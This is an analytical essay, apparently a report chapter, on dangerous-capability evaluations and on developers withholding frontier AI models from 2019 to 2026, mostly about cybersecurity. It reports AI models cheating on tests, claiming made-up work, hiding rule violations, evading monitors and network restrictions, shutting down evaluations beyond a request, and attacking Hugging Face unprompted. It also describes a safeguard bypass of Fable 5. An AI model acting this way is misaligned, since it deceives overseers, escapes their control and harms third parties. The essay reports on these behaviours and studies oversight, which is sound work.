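A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* cites research by Akhtar and colleagues (2026), who found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. When a dangerous-capability evaluation saturates, the developer also loses its easiest argument for safety, because a low score on a skill needed to cause a harm is good evidence that the model can't cause it. A high score still doesn't show that the model can cause the harm.

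Anthropic had used earlier models' failures on some of its AI research tasks as evidence that those models could not speed up research dramatically. Mythos Preview beat the thresholds for top human performance on all of the tasks, so they could no longer measure how close it was to speeding up research that much.

Anthropic turned to more subjective evidence. It asked 18 staff about the model. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it followed up with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't follow up. It relied mainly on the judgement of the official in charge of its policy, who had watched how staff used the model. Anthropic admits that the basis for that judgement is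 hard to explain to others.

This decision may well have been right. Staff reported being about four times as productive with the model, but research also needs computing power, and Anthropic estimated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled. Still, an outsider could check a failed test much more easily than an official's impression.

Researchers have looked for ways to get more out of saturated tests. The method of comparing pairs of correct solutions, which underestimated the first reasoning models, works much better when it uses the full record of how a model solved each problem. Hiding the written reasoning made the method's errors three to four times larger in coding, cybersecurity and science. Many developers don't show this reasoning to outsiders, so independent testers often lack the most useful part of the record.

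Scores can also be too high or too low. Mythos Preview found two new ways to cheat on the AI-research tests: it moved the work outside the part of the program that the test timed, and it found the data the grader would use and trained on them. Anthropic caught both and threw out the results, but an unnoticed cheat would have made the model look more capable than it was.

Mythos 5 had the opposite problem in biology. It scored 0.77 on a long virology task, below the bar of 0.80, where Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic found that the newer model wrote shorter answers and left out small steps that the graders gave credit for, so it didn't regard the lower score as a real loss of ability. That reading was reasonable, and it shows why a developer shouldn't treat a score just under the bar as proof of safety.

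Models can also detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. In about 29% of its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview had privately considered that it might be in a test.

### The 24-hour check before internal use

Most evaluations are designed around a model's release, but the developer's own staff start using the model well before then and may give it access to code, computers and confidential information. Anthropic used to let staff work with a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review before the model could act as an agent on internal systems.

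During those 24 hours, only a small group could use the model. Teams working on alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments at once. They checked whether the model was deliberately doing badly on dangerous-capability tests, replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers, and tried to persuade it to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. They found no sign of consistent hidden goals and recommended going ahead, although they noticed that the model was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without alerting a monitor. It also sometimes claimed to have done work it had made up.

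In the weeks after staff began using the model, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it shut down everyone's similar evaluations despite warnings to be careful. In another, it put internal technical material on a public website. In rare cases, it broke a rule and then tried to hide the violation. Anthropic says the review caught none of the most worrying behaviour, which became visible only when staff used the model under monitoring.

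Part of the explanation is that rare behaviours take many trials to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a tester needs about 3/p independent trials, where p is the probability that it happens in any one of them. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, so a tester would need at least 30,000 responses for that chance of seeing one. Clearly dishonest behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.0002%, which would take at least 1.5 million. A small group can't produce that many realistic examples in a day.

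The incidents also tended to happen in long sessions on computers with network access, which were hard to reproduce in automated tests. Keeping access to a small group limits the damage a bad model could do, but it also limits the variety of situations in which people see it work. More time wouldn't fully remove this conflict.

Some warning signs had already appeared during training. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get past network restrictions to download something that would make its task easier, and it succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic saw related behaviour at the time and was concerned, but could not tell how it would carry over to real use.

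Tests of Mythos Preview's tendencies were little help, because each version looked less risky than Opus 4.6 on every test that isolated its tendencies and decisions. The risk came from its greater ability and from the freedom staff gave it because it was usually reliable. Anthropic compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Developers therefore have to test how people will use a model as well as the model itself, and people tend to change how they use it once they trust it.

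Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with a rehearsal on an earlier version and more tests inside the tools its staff use. Google DeepMind's reviews before large internal deployments apply only to advanced AI-research capabilities. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed in public. The analysis is useful for outsiders, but staff may have been using the model for weeks by the time it is published.

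### Looking beyond a fixed list

In open-ended red-teaming, experts choose what to try and follow up on anything that surprises them, so they can find things a fixed test would miss. Several specialists who tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in biology separately noticed that it helped most on subjects where the user knew least. One warned that this impression might be partly false, because people are worse at spotting mistakes outside their own field.

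This kind of testing still depends on what the experts think to try and how well they use the model. In June, Anthropic wrote that getting the best scientific work from a model takes expertise in both the science and language models, as well as repeated attempts. A short session with a virologist might therefore reveal little. Results are also harder to compare across models when the testers and their questions change.

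Outside testers may have ideas that the developer didn't, and they have less reason to want a model released. METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release. Another group gave it an unpublished machine learning problem that researchers had solved through five key insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Anthropic treats this result as a lower bound because the testers had very little time. The public cannot see some of the most important evidence, because only external reviewers received the details behind Anthropic's claim that human researchers were responsible for the model's unusually large gains.

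Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company. They see a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. But the policy requires an outside review only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one. Anthropic concluded that neither Mythos Preview nor Mythos 5 had crossed that threshold.

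### A decision outside the framework

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of the model's hacking skills. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". None of the four thresholds in that policy, which is Anthropic's safety framework, concerns cyberattacks, and Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risk from the dangers it does cover remained low. The company could therefore have released the model to everyone without breaking the policy.

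A favourable reading is that the people in charge noticed a danger and acted on it, and that this matters more than whether a written policy required them to. Anthropic had tested its models' hacking abilities for years, although no threshold in that area required it to hold a model back, and those tests gave it the evidence it needed to act. This is a strong argument for testing more widely than a framework requires. If Anthropic had tested only for dangers with formal thresholds, it might have learned of the model's abilities from its customers.

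The case is much less encouraging about frameworks as a form of commitment. Frameworks are meant to commit a company to a course of action before it has a valuable product it wants to sell. Here, the most important decision of the year depended on the judgement of the company's leaders at the time. Different leaders, or the same ones under more pressure from competitors, could have decided the other way, and outsiders could not have accused the company of breaking a promise.

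A threshold for cyberattacks would have closed this gap. OpenAI had one, and responded within a day of concluding that Astra might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy had none, even though developers had discussed the danger of hacking for years and already knew how to measure it. That omission suggests that thresholds may also miss capabilities nobody has thought of yet.

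## Which models have been held back, and why?

Developers held back language models long before Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. They have done so in several ways, listed here roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Form | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Finishes the model but releases it later | GPT-4 |
| Staged release | Releases the model in steps, to more people or in larger versions | GPT-2 |
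| Service without open weights | Runs the model on its own computers and answers users' requests | GPT-3 |
| Safeguards that block some uses | Releases the model but stops it from handling certain requests | Claude Fable 5 |
| Restricted access | Gives the model only to chosen users, for chosen purposes | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Internal deployment only | Uses the model itself but doesn't release it | Mythos Preview before 7 April 2026 |
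| Not training | Pauses a training run or never starts it | OpenAI's two-week pause in 2026 |

Developers usually combine several of these. Keeping the weights private makes most of the others possible, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. It can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The ranking is rough, since a filter on security questions hardly affects a novelist but may make the model useless to someone who tests software for flaws.

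A developer may hold a model back because testing revealed a dangerous ability, or only because it fears the model might have one. Financial and legal concerns also influence these decisions, and a company's public explanation may leave out some of its reasons.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a passage in fluent prose. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. At first it published only a version with 124 million parameters. It released a 355-million version in May, a 774-million version in August and the full model in November. By then, OpenAI said, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

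OpenAI had seen GPT-2 write convincing text but only feared that it could cause harm. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, some researchers thought the decision to hold the model back was a wise precaution, while others called it a publicity stunt. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, told the US Congress in June 2019 that staged release was a prototype for responsible norms.

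OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020 and never published its weights. From June, approved customers could send requests to the model over the internet. OpenAI gave three reasons for this arrangement: sales would help pay for its research, few people could afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021 but kept the weights private.

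The Decoder describes how most of the industry then stopped withholding models and began releasing them after testing them and adding safeguards. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. It spent the time testing the model and training it to refuse harmful requests, some of which early versions had answered, so the delay was partly a response to what testers had found. OpenAI held back GPT-4's ability to interpret images for longer. It demonstrated the feature in March but did not offer it widely until September, partly because of concern that people would use it to identify strangers from photographs.

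OpenAI's technical report cited both competition and safety as reasons for keeping GPT-4's size, design and training compute secret, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

Voice-cloning models imitate a person's speech from a short recording, and several developers withheld them for fear of misuse. Microsoft announced VALL-E, which needed three seconds of speech, in January 2023 and did not release it. Meta withheld the model and code of its Voicebox system that June. In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, which needed 15 seconds, and gave it only to a small group of partners, citing the risk of impersonation in an election year. A year later, it still had not released the model widely. These companies had built the ability on purpose, so it was not unforeseen. Other companies were already selling voice cloning to the public.

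### The decision on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw early signs of unusual ability in Mythos Preview, which led it to add its 24-hour check before staff began using the model widely on 24 February 2026. Over the next six weeks of internal use, its researchers found how good the model was at attacking software. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. This was the first time it had published a system card for a model without releasing the model commercially.

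Anthropic attributes its decision to hold the model back "largely" to the cybersecurity skills found in testing. Biology does not seem to have been decisive, because the company judged that the risk of catastrophe from new biological or chemical weapons would have stayed low even after a general release, though it was quite uncertain about this.

Carlini and colleagues thought that releasing the model only to defenders at first would let them start fixing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. A model that finds flaws is useful both to people who want to fix software and to people who want to attack it. Security researchers had faced the same problem with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, but they are now an important tool for defenders. Carlini's team expects language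 models to follow the same path, because developers will eventually use them to fix mistakes before releasing new code. But old software is full of flaws that nobody has fixed, and attackers could have the advantage in the meantime if laboratories release such models carelessly.

This argument requires Anthropic to keep the ability from attackers only temporarily, but defenders must fix flaws faster than other developers catch up. Anthropic had little control over how fast either group worked.

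### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. Nine are technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work.

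Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. After using up their credits, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it wrote. Anthropic planned to introduce and improve new safeguards with a less dangerous Claude Opus model before making models as capable as Mythos Preview broadly available.

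The announcement also brought Anthropic publicity and introduced some of the world's largest companies to an expensive product. The software developer Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement about it, but he expected that Anthropic's caution was justified this time. That seems fair, since the danger could be real even if Anthropic benefited from announcing it, and Anthropic had far better evidence of danger than OpenAI had for GPT-2.

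On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations would eventually need access to the best defensive tools, far more than the roughly 200 in the programme.

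### One model under two names

Anthropic's solution was to offer the same underlying model in two forms. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners with some of those safeguards removed.

Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations for possible misuse. They look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which is copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier detects any of these, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A programmer who doesn't ask about these subjects therefore gets nearly the full ability of Mythos 5.

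The biology filter is very broad, partly because of another ability that Anthropic had not explicitly trained for. In one test, Anthropic's Mythos-class models outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the shell of a simple virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic says this is the simplest viral trait to predict in this context, so the result is far from showing that a model could design a dangerous virus. But the company was no longer confident that blocking a short list of weapons-related questions was enough, and chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

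Before the release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, though AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such tricks completely, so it requires that all traffic to these models be stored for 30 days to let it investigate attacks that get through.

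Only a week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It had been working on them for months and had doubled the staff working on them in the last month, so it may simply have finished. But outsiders can't tell how much the safeguards improved in that week and how much Anthropic changed its view of what was good enough.

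### The government's order

Fable 5 was available for three days. On 12 June, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

The immediate reason for this withdrawal was a legal order, which was prompted by fear of a capability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also produced a demonstration of how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and all eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

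In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new frontier model releases. It said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a good argument that this particular trick added little danger, but it is less useful for judging whether someone might find a worse one. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so nearly everything public about the technical dispute comes from Anthropic.

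Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to restore the restrictions.

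### Who can use the later versions

In November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again the same underlying model. Anthropic at first chose the partners who could use Mythos, but security teams and biologists can now apply for access through separate verification programmes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, prices start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

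The same page shows how quickly a restricted ability can spread to public models. Mythos 5.1, an earlier restricted model from Anthropic, scored 62% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test. Opus 5.5, the company's public general-purpose model, scored 68% with its safeguards turned off. Those safeguards now keep most users from the ability. This is probably why the cybersecurity programme also covers Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5.

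### OpenAI's tiers and the GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI launched its own programme on 5 February, two months before Glasswing (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). The launch came alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then the company's most capable model for cybersecurity. On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI began extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered its most trusted users GPT-5.4-Cyber.

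Anthropic and OpenAI initially disagreed about how to choose users. Anthropic selected organizations whose software many others depend on. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred to check people's identities and monitor how they used the model, automating these checks over time. This approach can include small companies and independent researchers, but stolen or false identities are a bigger problem when thousands of people have access. OpenAI later required stronger account security for users of its most permissive models.

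OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out the three levels of access in place by May. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders met fewer refusals when they analysed malicious software or checked a fix. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, was for a smaller group who needed to simulate attacks on systems they had permission to test. OpenAI did not expect it to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5. The public version differed mainly in refusing more requests, so anyone who got past its safeguards would have had much the same capability.

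In June, the US government asked OpenAI to show GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its release. OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 organizations on 26 June, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

The government had security concerns about GPT-5.6, but OpenAI's tests had not shown that the model reached the company's highest danger level. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found flaws in two browsers and some of the parts needed for an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI had planned extra safeguards and a phased release anyway. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said that government approval should not become the normal procedure because it keeps the best tools from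 everyone, including defenders. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government lifted the restrictions after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

### Astra and a pause in training

OpenAI's next case affected training as well as release. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week later. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. Another was an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated.

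OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of the training of Astra, its next model, because of something its models had done. That is a stronger reason to pause than a test score. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems better and add monitoring. It held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs, intended for future versions of Astra, for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. However, OpenAI always intended to resume the runs it paused.

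Astra had no part in the attack, but its test results gave OpenAI a second reason to wait. The company suspected on 7 August that the model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the computer.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. It argued that the safeguards were now good enough, citing tests of the model's behaviour. When OpenAI gave models extremely hard security tasks in a simulated environment, GPT-5.6 Sol without its normal safeguards tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals,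 so OpenAI also relies on classifiers and monitoring.

The public therefore received Astra late and without its most advanced cybersecurity functions. OpenAI gave those to a small group of testers, including the US government and organizations protecting critical infrastructure, and planned to expand access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Forlini quotes a spokesperson as saying the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", but OpenAI did not give the original date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

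Safeguards had already caused trouble for defenders. When Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face respond to the attack on its systems, the company turned to an open Chinese model. OpenAI knew that safeguards could hinder defenders. A few days after announcing Astra's possible danger level, it introduced a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported.

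### Google's cybersecurity models

Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model built for security work, on 21 July 2026 and restricted it to governments and trusted partners. They use it through CodeMender, a Google tool that finds and repairs flaws. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) notes that Google published neither its selection criteria nor a date for general release.

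Google later offered a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, to selected cloud customers, government agencies and security companies through its Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that it vets participants and allows only defensive and research uses. Google developed this ability deliberately, so its concern was misuse, as with the voice-cloning models. The restriction also has a commercial side, since Google can offer its cloud customers access to the model.

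### Withholding a discovery

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of a discovery rather than a model. They jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms or publish the methods. They had told the US government first. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

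The reason was again a capability found in testing, but none of the usual ways of holding back a model would have been enough. A developer can filter a model's answers or close a user's account, but once a method of attack is public, people can use it without the model that produced it.

Security researchers often keep a flaw secret until someone has fixed it, usually with a deadline. Carlini and colleagues, for example, promised to reveal the flaws behind their published fingerprints within 135 days of reporting them to the people responsible. Those flaws were mistakes in particular programs, which their makers can correct. A weakness in an algorithm's mathematics may affect every program that uses it, and all of them may have to switch to another algorithm, so it is much harder to say when publication would be safe. Until the weaknesses are published, most cryptographers can't check how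 serious they are or whether other algorithms share them.

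## Does holding a model back reduce the danger?

Holding a model back can give defenders time to fix software before attackers have an equally capable tool, and it can give the developer time to build safeguards for a later release. Anthropic tried to use the time for both when it held back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

A developer that withholds a model can also release it later, but it can't take back open weights once they are published. AISI adds that users can often remove an open model's refusals easily, and that the developer can't improve the model's safeguards after release. A developer that is unsure how dangerous a model is therefore has good reason to wait. This reason doesn't determine how long to wait, and the delay only helps if people use the time to reduce the danger.

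### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos Preview to defenders, is the best test so far. Companies that found flaws in their own software could fix them quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. But outsiders can't see most of this work. When partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix their own products, the fixes don't appear in Anthropic's public figures, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German technology site.

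Those figures cover open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026), a site for security announcements, quotes the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November on its public dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

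VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, gives a lower number in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed, just 15 of them added since early September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that Anthropic had told maintainers about another 4,866. According to KIberblick, the counts differ because VulnCheck used the flaws with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. The larger number is therefore the better measure, but it is still only about one flaw in eight.

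The backlog of unpatched flaws also grew between the two dates, from about 1,500 to about 4,460, because maintainers patched 532 flaws and received reports of 3,491 more. At that rate of patching, they would need nearly four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The estimate is rough because many of the reports were recent and some of the flaws are minor. A released patch also protects only the people who install it.

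People have to check and fix the flaws. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. KIberblick reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, spent hours in May checking five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed. Only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. According to VulnCheck, the curl project later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine.

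Offering a fix along with the report may help. The security company Trail of Bits runs a similar programme that also submits proposed fixes, and by August maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 (23%) of the 2,036 possible bugs it had reported. The two programmes cover different projects, so the comparison is only suggestive. Anthropic also says that business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, which is on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code. Defenders therefore got some of the benefit without the restricted model.

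VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. But a programme that succeeded in getting flaws fixed before anyone attacked them would produce the same result. The count also leaves out any flaws that attackers found themselves.

### How long the head start lasted

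OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019. That August, before OpenAI released it, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, published their own version of the same size. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder, thought at the time that the staged release had not been very useful because the work was so easy to replicate, though it might set a precedent.

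Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the two models did about equally well in AISI's simulated attack on a company network. But the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse. For an attacker, the more important date is when a similar model becomes available without safeguards, which usually means with open weights.

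Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on the test. In July 2026, AISI put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry, found a similar gap for GLM-5.3, a later Chinese model. Open-weight models seem to catch up faster in general ability. Epoch AI reports that the lag on its main index has averaged four months since January. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

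The restricted ability is now largely public. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer, published the model's weights in November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and five months after it released Mythos 5 to its partners.

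Moonshot says it tried to limit the danger by reducing the model's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This could help if the skill is hard to restore, but anyone with the weights can try to train it back in. AISI's results also show that the model kept much of its ability to carry out long attacks.

Attackers may not need an unknown flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. Defenders therefore have to write fixes and get them installed quickly. In October, a wave of critical flaws in widely used software became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when the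 cyber risks of AI started to materialize. The timing fits the warnings from April, but it doesn't show how much any particular model contributed.

Others catching up limits what a temporary delay can achieve, but it is a weak objection to the delay because Anthropic never expected to keep the ability to itself. High- and critical-severity flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average. Five to seven months is therefore plenty of time for a well-staffed company, but far too little for volunteers with thousands of reports to read.

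### Who gets access, and who loses it

When developers choose who can use a restricted model, they also choose who can defend themselves first. The first Glasswing partners included some of the world's largest technology companies and one bank, while their smaller competitors had to wait. Governments have also gained influence over these choices. In June 2026, US officials cut foreign nationals off from two Claude models, and OpenAI initially showed GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved.

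Supporters of open models say that holding models back leaves out too many defenders. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Both points have some merit. Hugging Face had skilled staff who could use an open model in an emergency, but many hospitals don't.

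Developers can answer part of the objection by giving more people access. Anthropic extended Glasswing from about 50 organizations to about 200 in June. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that by October the company had combined Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access. Wider access is fairer, but every new user is another possible source of a leak.

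The risk of leaks grows quickly as more organizations get access. If each organization has a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does in a given year is about 40% with 50 organizations and about 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, but with any similar number, a developer should expect some leaks.

However, leaked access is much less serious than leaked weights. The developer can close a stolen account and see what the thief did with it, but stolen weights are as hard to recall as openly released ones, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Restricting access therefore depends on the developer's own security at least as much as on its choice of partners.

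### Advertising and proof

Calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity. VulnCheck was surprised by how little evidence came with the launch of Glasswing and wondered whether it was "more of an overhyped marketing campaign". In *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog "I've done some things", a programmer suspected that Mythos Preview was simply too expensive to offer widely while Anthropic was short of computing capacity.

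Both motives are plausible, and neither rules out a real danger. The high price of Mythos Preview fits the cost explanation. But Anthropic still put strict filters on the public version of the model's successor. The filters affected too few sessions to save much computing power, and they made the model less useful to some paying customers.

Outsiders still have trouble checking claims about a model they can't use. Anthropic's published fingerprints, which now cover 7,349 findings, can prove when Anthropic had a report, but not that the flaw was serious. KIberblick mentions a count in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

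People without access can also test part of the claim. *Will It Mythos?* tests whether other models, given the code from before the fixes and no hints, can find nine flaws that Mythos found. The results can show how unusual Mythos is at finding flaws, but not at exploiting them. AISI's tests are better evidence about attacks, because the institute used Mythos Preview itself and didn't depend on Anthropic's choice of examples. A developer that withholds a model can answer much of this objection by giving independent testers early access and letting them publish what they find.

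Another objection is that a company can only hold back a dangerous model after building it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes the journalist Casey Newton, who called Glasswing's premise, that building dangerous models first is the only way to protect people from them, "deeply uncomfortable". Such a model can also cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

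### A withheld model still acts inside the company

A developer usually keeps using a model that it withholds from the public. Its staff have the model write code and run experiments, and its testers remove safeguards to find out what it can do. Withholding the model makes misuse by customers much harder, but it doesn't prevent theft of the weights, misuse by employees, or damage caused by the model itself.

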